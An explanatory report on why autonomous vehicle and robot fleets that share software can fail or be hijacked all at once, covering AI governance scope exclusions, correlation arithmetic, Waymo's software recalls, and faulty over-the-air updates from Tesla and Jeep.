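# Fleet-Wide Failure and Remote Hijacking of Autonomous Vehicles and Robots

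## Why a shared driver raises the question

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. Driver assistance can steer and brake but needs a human to supervise it. US rules on connected vehicles make a similar distinction, defining an automated driving system as one that can perform "the entire dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis, according to the copy hosted by CustomsMobile. When the government proposed the wording, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, welcomed the exclusion of driver assistance.

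Cars and robots both use a policy, the learned or programmed rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does. In some newer machines, the policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

Companies mostly run autonomous vehicles and robots in fleets. One operator's robotaxis, or one maker's humanoid robots, typically use the same software, receive the same updates and depend on the same servers. In a fleet-wide failure, one defect or outage makes many of them fail. In a remote hijacking, an attacker takes control of machines from a distance and may reach many of them by the same route. Failures are correlated when they tend to happen together because the machines share something, and the defect, event or attacker behind them is the common cause.

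### The case for calling the harm local

Rules for advanced AI mostly do not cover driving models, and there is a respectable argument for that. The argument is that harm from a driving model stays near each vehicle and comes to the sector's regulator one accident at a time. A language model can give the same dangerous instructions to a million people, but a car can hit only what is near it. The crash leaves wreckage and a police report, and a road-safety regulator can demand a repair before the same fault has hurt many others. A stolen copy of the model can do very little on a stranger's laptop because it has no vehicle to control.

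Writers on AI governance tend to assume this claim when they set the scope of a rule, rather than argue for it. Much of the discussion concerns training-compute thresholds, which trigger legal duties when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend such thresholds as a first filter for general-purpose models but concede that "some high-compute models may pose minimal concerns". They add that many risks "stem from the context and way in which AI models are applied", and that rules for the application should deal with those risks, for example in education, hiring and public services. They do not apply either remark to cars, but both easily fit a driving model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) comes closer. It lists object recognition in autonomous vehicles among the legitimate workloads that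 a lower threshold would disrupt, because that work takes more compute than any of the harmful campaigns the paper profiles.

The clearest exemption comes from people who are otherwise very worried about AI. *Article IV*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, is draft treaty text that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It would let the treaty's executive council, by a two-thirds vote, grant carveouts for self-driving vehicles among other things, even above the limit. The treaty's director-general must deem the activity safe, and runs above the limit stay under oversight. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, explains the same numbers and names the same carveout. The exemption follows from the treaty's purpose, which is to stop anyone from building superintelligence,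 since a better lane-change model is not an obvious step towards that. The drafters did not set out to estimate how many people a fleet could hurt.

The same is true of most of the other exclusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write, covers only general-purpose AI and concludes: "Narrow systems such as self-driving cars are therefore out of scope." Yet the same passage counts models that handle "robotic actions" as general-purpose, so a household robot with a broad enough model might be in scope while a robotaxi is not. Under European guidelines, according to the law firm Freshfields, a model that meets the compute criterion but can do only narrow tasks does not count as general-purpose either. The US federal framework of summer 2026 concerns "highly capable general-purpose AI models",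 as quoted by the Center for American Progress.

None of this is evidence that the harm is small, because a narrow system can be deployed in a very large number of places at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) restricts its scope to general-purpose systems but acknowledges that narrow AI "can also be highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective".

Some recent documents go the other way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes embodied systems (robots and vehicles) in its definition of frontier AI if they are built on frontier models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) puts autonomous vehicles, surgical robots and industrial automation in its high-risk tier, and scores them high on "blast radius" and on how hard their actions are to reverse. But it does so because these machines work in public, safety-critical places. This reason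 still concerns one machine and its surroundings, so someone who holds the containment view could accept nearly all of it.

Heim and Koessler's own work contains a better objection. They treat a model's capabilities as a rough guide to how widely people will use it and how heavily they will rely on it, "and therefore the stakes if it fails". They also suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. For driving, the equivalent measure is the number of vehicles running one policy, plus everyone who shares the road with them.

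### How one fleet works

The details differ from company to company, but a robotaxi fleet works roughly as follows.

The company collects driving data from its own cars and from simulation, and uses it to train a policy in a data centre. Training produces one set of learned numbers, the weights. Engineers test the policy and combine it with the rest of the car's software to produce a release. They sign the release with a signing key, a secret the maker uses to mark updates as genuine so that machines accept them. The company then sends the release by radio network as an over-the-air update, which doesn't require a visit to a workshop. A careful company uses a staged rollout, sending the update to a small share of the fleet first and to more cars if nothing goes wrong. Each car checks the signature and installs its copy.

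The car's own computers do the driving, but the car also exchanges data and commands with the fleet server, the computers that serve all the machines. The server assigns rides, sends map changes and road closures, and collects logs for the next round of training. When a car meets a scene it cannot resolve, it can request remote assistance from people who advise it without steering it directly. If it still cannot continue, it is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, ideally at the kerb. If the company finds a safety defect, it reports the defect to the regulator and fixes it with new software, a process called a software recall.

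Cars in a fleet have separate bodies and drive on different streets, but they share the model weights, the software release, the signing key, the server, the map, the mobile network and the pool of remote staff. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, sorts such systems into four layers: physical interaction, system and middleware (the software between the hardware and the programs that make decisions), algorithm and decision, and cloud-edge and data. It focuses mainly on how a fault or an attack in one layer spreads to another until it has physical consequences. In a fleet, a fault that starts in the cloud layer can reach every car.

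The shared parts do not all fail in the same way, though, and the differences matter a good deal:

- A mistake in the weights is present in every car, but it shows only when a car meets the scene that triggers it. Failures may be spread over months.
- A bad release takes effect as cars install it, so the pace of the rollout sets the pace of the damage.
- A server or network outage reaches every connected car at once. How much harm it does depends on what the cars can do without a connection.
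- Remote assistance can fail from load alone. A staff large enough for an ordinary day may be far too small when hundreds of cars ask for advice in the same ten minutes.
- Someone who steals the signing key, or gains control of the server, can choose which machines to reach and when.

An attack can also spread without any central part. A flaw is wormable if it lets one compromised machine compromise others without human help. In that case, the machines share the flaw and some way of reaching each other.

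One could say that the fleet has a single driver with thousands of bodies. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, takes a similar view in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, written for a US Senate committee in February 2026. He argues that "automated vehicles are operated by the companies that develop and deploy them". He warns both of malicious people who use cars and computers as weapons and of the power that a handful of companies could gain over everyday life.

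### Four properties under one word

Calling a failure "contained" can mean that each machine does limited harm, that few machines are involved, that they don't all fail at the same moment, or that someone can stop or undo the damage. The case for containment is strong in the first sense, but people who make it tend to assume the other three.

A machine's mass, speed and surroundings limit the harm it can do, and sharing software with other machines does not raise that limit. A car can kill its passengers and several people nearby, a sidewalk delivery robot can do much less harm, and a tanker lorry can do more.

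The number of machines that fail or are hijacked at once depends on how many share the defect or take commands from the compromised server, not on how far any one machine can reach. Maple, Davies and colleagues (2020) explain in *CyRes* that mechanical parts differ slightly and wear differently, so failures come "one device at a time", and standard safety calculations rely on that. A digital fault, however, "could manifest in all digitally identical systems at the same time". They propose introducing deliberate differences between vehicles, which the user would not notice but which might keep one attack from working on all of them. The paper is a short statement of principle with no measurements, but its description of what identical software makes possible is hard to dispute.

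The timing of failures matters for two reasons. When failures are spread out, the early ones serve as warnings, and a regulator can learn from accidents only if there is time between them. Simultaneous failures can also interact. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2017), in *Collective behavior and emergent risks*, simulated highway traffic in which an attacker disables every autonomous car at once. Flow dropped substantially once the disabled cars made up more than 10 to 20% of traffic. With half the cars autonomous, peak flow fell by nearly 60%, and dense traffic stopped altogether. Drivers can change lanes to get around one disabled car, but when disabled cars happen to line up across all the lanes, they block everything behind them.

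That result comes from a straight stretch of road with no exits, and a few thousand robotaxis spread over several cities fall far short of a 10% share. The paper's observation about a proposed defence is more useful for present fleets. Others had suggested that a car should disable itself when it detects an intrusion. This is sensible for one car, but if a widespread attack triggers the defence in many cars at once, the disabled cars themselves block the road. A minimal risk condition has the same weakness, since stopping is safe partly because the other cars keep going.

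Maple and colleagues offer a way to measure whether the harm can be stopped or undone in time. They track P(t), the average performance of all vehicles at time t, from 1 (everything works) down to 0 (nothing does). An incident has a time to failure, when P(t) first drops below the minimum at which the system is useful, and a time to recovery. It also has a point of catastrophe, t_c, which can be defined in several ways, such as the moment when a fix no longer makes financial sense. The time T that the company needs to detect the problem, understand it and respond must be less than t_c. They think it unrealistic to guarantee this for every possible event in autonomous vehicles, so they aim to make catastrophe rare enough for insurance and some accepted risk to cover.

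Central control can also help contain a failure, although it can't undo any deaths the failure has already caused. The company can order every car to pull over through the same server that could spread a bad command, and it can repair a faulty update through the channel that delivered it. This works as long as the company still controls the channel and the machines can still receive messages. If an update breaks a car's ability to take updates, someone has to go to the car to fix it.

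### The same average, a different worst day

The difference between a scattered failure and a shared one is easy to miss in safety statistics, because it does not change the average. Take a fleet of N machines, each of which fails on a given day with probability p. Failing might mean stopping dead in a live lane. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two machines: 0 if one machine's failure carries no information about another's, 1 if they always fail together. Then:

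Expected number of failures = Np

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The expected number does not contain r. The variance does, because it adds up two sorts of term: each machine contributes p(1 − p) on its own, and each ordered pair of machines contributes a further r × p(1 − p). A fleet of 4,000, which is the order of size of the robotaxi operator Waymo's, has about 16 million ordered pairs. So even a tiny correlation soon outweighs everything else. With p = 0.001 a day:

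| Correlation r | Mean failures a day | Standard deviation | What the days look like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | about 2 | almost always 10 or fewer |
| 0.01 | 4 | about 13 | depends on the common cause |
| 1 | 4 | about 126 | none on 999 days, then all 4,000 on one |

With r = 0, a day with 20 or more failures happens about once in 100 million days, so a city could easily plan how many tow trucks such a fleet would need.

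Even an exact value for the correlation in the middle row would not determine how many cars could fail on the worst day. Suppose a shared fault stops all 4,000 cars on one day in 100,000, and cars otherwise fail independently at just under 4 a day. The correlation is about 0.01. It is also about 0.01 if a milder fault stops about 400 cars on one day in 1,000, with between 3 and 4 failures on a normal day. The mean and standard deviation are the same in both cases, but about ten times as many cars fail on the worst day in the first. To estimate the worst day, one would need to know what the common cause is and how much of the fleet it reaches.

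A larger fleet does not help either. If the fleet grows tenfold, the mean rises to 40. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 6, which is small relative to the mean because independent failures tend to average out in a large fleet. With r = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 127, more than three times the mean.

The formula treats every pair of machines alike, but cars in one city share a mobile network and a power grid that cars elsewhere do not. It also suits accidents better than attacks, because attacks are not random and an attacker would presumably choose the day when failures would do the most harm.

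A harder problem is that a fleet's record can yield an accurate failure rate but almost no evidence of how correlated the failures are. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* quotes a remark, from a discussion of how to measure AI capabilities, that "For autonomous vehicles, what matters is how often they cause a crash." Counting crashes is a good way to estimate p. But in the fleet where everything fails together on one day in 100,000, there is about a 96% chance that ten years of records contain no such day. The operator would then see about 4 failures a day with a standard deviation of about 2, just as if r were zero. Evidence about the correlation has to come from examining what the machines share and from the occasions when a shared part did break.

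## Waymo's software recalls: the same defect in every car

Recall reports filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, are public and must include the number of vehicles involved and an estimate of the percentage that have the defect. Waymo's estimate was 100% in its reports on floods, school buses and freeway construction zones. For a badly welded bracket, the estimate might be a few per cent, since only some brackets came out wrong.

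### One flooded road and 3,791 cars

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. No one was hurt, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that a car with the defect "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. So the sensors had worked, and the fault was in how the software used their output.

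Only one car had driven into the flood, but Waymo recalled 3,791 because every car capable of driverless operation had the defect, across two generations of the driving system. Waymo could count the affected cars without inspecting them because it owns them all and knows which ones can drive without a human and what software each one has. The production period in the filing runs from March 2022 to 20 April 2026, so the defect may have been in the fleet for years before the recall.

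The period ends on 20 April because Waymo changed the cars that day. It used weather-related controls and new map data to keep them off higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. Every affected car had this interim remedy by the end of the day, four days before the company's Safety Board decided on a recall. The remedy made cars less likely to encounter deep water but did not change what they do when they encounter it.

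Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the company had not supplied one, and required an amended report. Later that month, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributed the suspension to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas, two weeks after the recall.

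### A new release and the school buses

The school-bus recall of December 2025 shows how an update can put a defect into cars that had been driving correctly. Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps a car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that this feature had been in the cars for some time without causing the defect. The release of 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

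Each part is sensible on its own, since a robotaxi should avoid blocking buses and engineers will always want better predictions. The fault came from combining them, so a test of either part alone could easily miss it.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had new software by the time the Safety Board decided to conduct it.

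### Thirteen entries into freeway construction zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone on a freeway. Five more Waymo cars did the same on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

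That makes 13 entries. Waymo also mentions unspecified "other events" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The report gives two causes, which could occur together: the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The recall covered all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may already be inside one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter a zone.

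Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts this as the sixth recall of Waymo's fleet. The first, in February 2024, covered 444 cars, after two of them hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. Waymo recalled 672 cars in June 2024 after one drove into a utility pole, and 1,212 in May 2025 after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled 950 cars in November 2023. A human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the pedestrian and then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

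### Why some of the failures came together

Every car in each recall had the same defect, but it caused errors only when the car encountered a trigger, such as deep water on a fast road or a row of cones across a lane. The 12 school-bus citations, for example, were spread over seven weeks in a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

The freeway entries were much less evenly spread, with 12 of the 13 on two days. If 13 events fell at random over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance that at least one day would have seven or more is about one in two million. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that time, but even over a shorter period, this clustering would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

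The likely explanation is that a closure stays in place for hours, and every Waymo car that arrives meets the same cones with the same policy. Human drivers also make mistakes at confusing closures, but they differ in caution, attention and knowledge of the road, so one driver's mistake predicts the next driver's behavior less well. The two cars that hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix are a small, clear example of cars with the same policy repeating a mistake.

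So for a defect in driving behaviour, the number of cars that could fail on the worst day depends on how many meet the trigger before someone stops them. A closed lane affects the cars routed along one freeway in an evening. A storm can affect many more because it can put deep water in front of cars all over a city within an hour. Outsiders would find it hard to say how many. Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet sizes, and journalists have had to estimate them city by city.

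### Correcting a fleet and withdrawing it

But shared driving software is also much easier to correct than millions of human drivers. State school-transport directors estimated that US drivers illegally passed stopped school buses about 43.5 million times in the 2022–23 school year. When one driver does this, other drivers learn nothing from it, whereas a robotaxi company can change the behaviour of every car it owns before any regulator opens an investigation. It can also take all its cars off a type of road, or off the streets of a whole city, on the same morning.

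Waymo's record shows how quickly this can happen:

| Problem | First known event | Restriction on driving | New software in every affected car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | none in the filing | 17 November 2025 |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | after the first Phoenix events, and again after those of 18 May | 29 June 2026 |
| Flooded higher-speed roads | 20 April 2026 | same day | still in development in May 2026 |
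| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | 11 November in California, then nationwide | still in development in late November 2026 |

Restrictions took hours or days, while new software took weeks or months. That is still fast for a car recall, which can leave faulty parts on the road for years because owners do not bring their cars in.

A software update can reach every car without fixing the defect, though. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus remedy had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every car had the remedy, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents.

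The freeway remedy also failed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. That same week, a Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway police weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson points out that the incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions taken after the May incidents.

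On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had not yet finished a remedy for it. The company said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The other concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces that recall to a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the software update for that recall on 6 November.

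A driving policy is harder to repair than a faulty brake hose, because a mechanic who replaces the hose can be fairly sure that the fault has gone. Engineers can test a changed policy on the scenes that went wrong and on many variations of them, but the next closure will have its cones in a different arrangement. The claim that a company can correct its fleet within days is therefore only partly right. Waymo delivered corrections to every car within days or weeks, but at least one kind of failure came back, and NHTSA is investigating whether another did too.

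Withdrawing cars is more dependable because it does not require anyone to understand the fault. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo had been tracking the storm and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. It paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. By then, one car was blocking a flooded intersection in San Francisco and another had broken down elsewhere in the city. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several cars causing traffic jams. The April restrictions concerned higher-speed roads, so they may not have applied on these city streets.

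The company paused its Bay Area service before cars could get stuck in the next storm. The pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides, KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* reports. City officials had asked residents to avoid nonessential travel, though many human drivers presumably still went out.

A storm is close to the ideal case for withdrawing cars, because forecasters announce it days ahead and the company still has full contact with its cars. There is no forecast for a power cut like the one that stopped Waymo cars in San Francisco in December 2025. Someone also has to decide to withdraw the cars, and a state regulator can order this only within its own state, even though cars in other states run the same software. The California DMV's order did not apply to Waymo's freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami or Austin,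 which Waymo chose to stop. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo made that decision days after the order.

### From 4,488 robotaxis to two million Teslas

Each of the two November recalls covers 4,488 cars, apparently Waymo's whole driverless fleet and its latest count. In September 2025, the company had confirmed only that it had more than 2,000 cars. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027, and *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The Next Web calls Waymo by far the largest commercial operation of its kind.

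Shared software already runs in far more cars than that, but with a human in the driver's seat. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States, about 450 times Waymo's present fleet, because its driver-assistance system Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla responded with an over-the-air update that added more alerts and checks. It had already recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 because of how its more advanced system, sold as Full Self-Driving, behaved at intersections and around speed limits. In January 2024, it recalled another 1.6 million cars in China over misuse of assisted steering. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, into traffic violations by Full Self-Driving.

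A human supervisor should make shared defects less dangerous. If the same software error appears in two million cars, many of the drivers will brake or take the wheel, whereas nobody in a robotaxi has that job. But the defect behind Tesla's December 2023 recall was in the part of the system meant to keep drivers attentive, so their supervision was less independent of the software than it seemed. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part.

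Private ownership also makes defects harder to correct. Tesla can send an update to its customers' cars, but it cannot keep those cars off the road during a storm, as Waymo can with its own. When NHTSA began examining whether the December 2023 remedy was adequate, one of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse that part. Withdrawing cars from the road is therefore a much weaker safeguard for the largest groups of cars that share software than for fleets of a few thousand cars with a single owner.

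### A safer average and a worse worst day

Waymo's defenders can accept most of this and still argue that its cars prevent far more harm than their shared defects cause. The evidence on ordinary driving is strong. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They based the human crash rates on police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive and for injuries that never reach the police. They counted every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. By September 2026, Waymo put its reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Rivers.

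This comparison has several limits. All the researchers worked for Waymo, although they published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. The study left out freeways, where the construction-zone failures occurred. The mileage was also too small to measure deaths well. US drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have less than one in 56.7 million. Withdrawing cars in some of the worst weather also favors Waymo, because the human figures include everyone who drove through it. That probably makes only a small difference, since storms bad enough to stop the service are rare.

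These limits don't make it likely that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on ordinary streets. A Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, and two federal agencies are investigating. But the recalls mostly concern unusual scenes. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes the cars as very adept in normal conditions and prone to trouble in unexpected ones. Most of the tens of millions of miles in a fleet's average are driven in normal conditions, so the average can be excellent even if every car would make the same mistake in a flood.

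Whether the lower average makes up for a larger worst case depends partly on how often the worst case happens. If each of the 4,488 cars drove 45,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover about 200 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths over that distance. If the robotaxis avoided 80% of them, they would save about 1.9 lives a year, though the 80% is an assumption because there is so little data on deaths. A fleet-wide failure that killed 100 people would cancel this benefit only if it happened more often than about once in 50 years. If the fleet grew to 20,000 cars and the worst failure grew in proportion, the lives saved each year and the deaths in that failure would both be about four and a half times as large, so the threshold would still be about once in 50 years.

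For defects like the ones in these recalls, the cars' average safety probably matters more than the risk of a fleet-wide failure. The triggers were mostly local, the cars usually avoided collisions even when they made mistakes, and Waymo stepped in before there were many failures. It is hard to imagine errors around closed lanes and school buses leading to a failure that kills 100 people twice a century. But the recalls contain almost no information about how often an attack or a faulty command from the fleet server might kill that many people, so there is no estimate yet to compare with the 50-year threshold.

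The arithmetic also makes the choice look starker than it is. It would matter a great deal to a regulator deciding whether to allow or ban robotaxis. Most decisions are about how to run a fleet already on the road, such as whether to update every car at once or how much rain should trigger a pause. Waymo gave up some rides when it paused its Bay Area service on 23 November, but the pause did not make its cars less safe on a dry day.

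## Faulty updates: Tesla in 2021 and Jeep in 2025

Waymo's school-bus release took nearly a month to reach most of the fleet, and the failures that followed came one at a time. A bad update can cause failures much faster. Tesla in October 2021 and Jeep in October 2025 each sent customers an update that caused cars to malfunction within a day.

### How an update reaches a car

Engineers first build the release by turning source code and, for a driving system, trained weights into a package for particular computers in particular car models. They test the package in simulation, then on benches that connect a car's computers without the rest of the car, and then in test cars. The maker then signs the package. The signature proves who made it and that nobody has altered it since. It is no evidence that the software works, and the faulty Tesla and Jeep releases were both genuine.

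During a staged rollout, the maker watches for error logs and complaints from the first cars before sending the package to more. Cars may download a package while driving, but they normally install it only when parked. FCA US, which sells Jeeps in the United States, described this process in *Global Telematics Box Module (TBM) Firmware Over The Air (FOTA) Update* (2025), a bulletin to dealers about an earlier Jeep update. Updates go out in phases and install only when the car is in Park with the ignition off. Owners could postpone that earlier update but not refuse it permanently.

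The maker also needs a way to restore the old version. Some cars keep it in a second area of memory and switch to it if the new one fails to start. That doesn't help when the new version starts normally and malfunctions an hour later. The maker then has to notice the problem and either command the cars to switch back or send out the old version again as a new update.

### Tesla: false alarms from a chip that had been asleep

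Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta to the customers who were testing it. Despite its name, the system only assists the driver, so each car had a human in charge.

Tesla's driving computer has two chips. One goes into a low-power state when the parked car is in Sentry Mode, which watches its surroundings, or in standby for Summon, which moves the car without anyone in it. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the release could break communication between the chips when the car woke up. The neural networks that process video on the affected chip then ran less consistently. They could report a negative velocity for other vehicles, presumably as if traffic moving normally were coming towards the Tesla. The car could then sound a collision warning or brake by itself, and a driver behind might not stop in time.

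Tesla received the first complaints on Sunday morning. Within hours, it cancelled the release for cars that had not yet installed it. On cars that had, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier software version, or did both. By evening, engineers could reliably reproduce the fault, had found its cause and had written a fix. They tested the fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, about a day and a half after the faulty release. Tesla counted 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries.

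In a filing on 29 October, Tesla reported 11,704 cars in the recall, all but 17 of which already had the correction. In December it raised the number to 11,728, and by then all of them were running corrected software.

The failure was in testing. The fault appeared only when a car had been asleep in one of two modes and then met other vehicles, so a test that always began with a normal start would miss it. Tesla reproduced the fault reliably within a day of hearing about it, so it was not a rare random glitch. A test that woke the car from Sentry Mode and then drove it in traffic could probably have caught it.

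The rollout partly worked, because the fault reached only the beta testers, a small first group whose cars numbered about 0.6% of the two million Tesla recalled in December 2023. Within that group, though, Tesla seems to have sent the release to almost everyone at once, since over 11,000 cars were running it before the company withdrew it.

The withdrawal worked well, but it left some of the cars without automatic emergency braking until the correction arrived, so a driver who failed to notice a stopped lorry had one less protection. Accepting that risk for a day or two was probably right, because drivers rarely need emergency braking and the false alarms were already happening.

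Tesla had repaired nearly all the cars before it filed the recall. It still had to file because NHTSA's position, quoted by InsideEVs, is that a maker who fixes a safety defect over the air must also file a recall notice. NHTSA had taken that position over an earlier update that Tesla released without a recall. The cause of the false braking and Tesla's hour-by-hour response are public because of this requirement.

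### Jeep: a modem update that cut the drive power

The Jeep Wrangler 4xe is a plug-in hybrid. Its telematics module handles the car's mobile connection, and a separate computer, the hybrid control processor, manages the power that drives the wheels. On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent out new software for the telematics module. A company representative on an owners' forum corrected reports from several outlets that the update was for the infotainment system.

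After the update, communication between the two computers could be incomplete, which could make the hybrid processor reset. A reset while driving could cut drive power without warning, according to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* (2025) describes one owner who installed the update in the morning and later lost power on an interstate at 70 mph. The owner reached the shoulder, restarted, drove about five miles and lost power again. Another owner told Hurd of five shutdowns within two blocks, as reported in *Jeep Wrangler 4xe Owners Still Waiting for Answers* (2025). Installing the update only in Park did not prevent these failures, because the installation went smoothly and the trouble began on the next drive.

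Jeep cancelled the update that Friday evening. But the representative told owners that the company could not remove it from a car that had already downloaded it, even if the owner had not yet seen the prompt to install. After 6 p.m. on Saturday, Jeep released a fix that restored the previous version. It needed no action on the screen, as Bell explains in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* (2025), but the car had to be on for at least 10 minutes in good mobile coverage. A Jeep that had broken down without a signal could not receive it. Owners also could not easily check which version they had, because the number on the screen was for the infotainment software and did not change. Some dealers who took in towed Jeeps did not know that an update was to blame.

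The company's formal safety process moved more slowly than its engineers did. FCA US opened its defect investigation on Tuesday 14 October. The same day, NHTSA phoned to report more than 200 complaints, and Canada's transport ministry emailed about another seven. FCA US itself had 111 customer-assistance records and 69 field reports, some dating back to the previous Friday. It declared a safety defect on 16 October, when it knew of no accidents or injuries. The US recall covers 24,238 Jeeps, and The Car Guide's *Jeep High Voltage Recall #2025571* (2025) lists another 1,707 in Canada.

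Tesla had found its root cause within a day, but FCA US left the cause blank in its filing. It reported a change to the "backend policy" as an interim measure while it worked on a permanent remedy. That remedy was still in development when the company mailed letters to owners on 20 November, according to *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025), an online recall listing. Hurd (2025) points out in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* that owners could use their cars in the meantime because returning to the old version cured the fault. They lost little by going without the update, since it had not been repairing anything critical.

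Testing and withdrawal clearly failed, and the rollout probably did too. The tests did not reveal what a modem could do to the computer that powers the wheels, and cancelling the update could not remove copies that cars had already downloaded. FCA US does not say in its recall report whether it released the update in phases. If there were phases, the first was far too large, since the company cancelled the update within hours and still recalled 24,238 cars based on update records.

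Jalopnik's writer, who used to work in software, criticises Jeep for releasing an update late on a Friday, when the people who could fix it were going home. Tesla released its update on a Saturday night, which was hardly better timing, but it had engineers working throughout Sunday.

### What a staged rollout can catch

Both updates were small compared with the one that the security company CrowdStrike sent to computers around the world on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sent it to all of them at once, without trying it on a small group first, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time.

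How much a staged rollout can catch depends on how often the fault shows itself. Suppose an update causes one dangerous event per 100,000 miles, at random. Once the updated cars have driven m miles between them:

Chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−m/100,000)

At one event per 100,000 miles, the chance of seeing at least one reaches 95% at about 300,000 miles. Forty cars driving 150 miles a day each cover 6,000 miles a day, so they would take about 50 days to drive that far. A fleet of 4,000 would cover 600,000 miles a day and average about six events a day, with an even chance of the first one within three hours.

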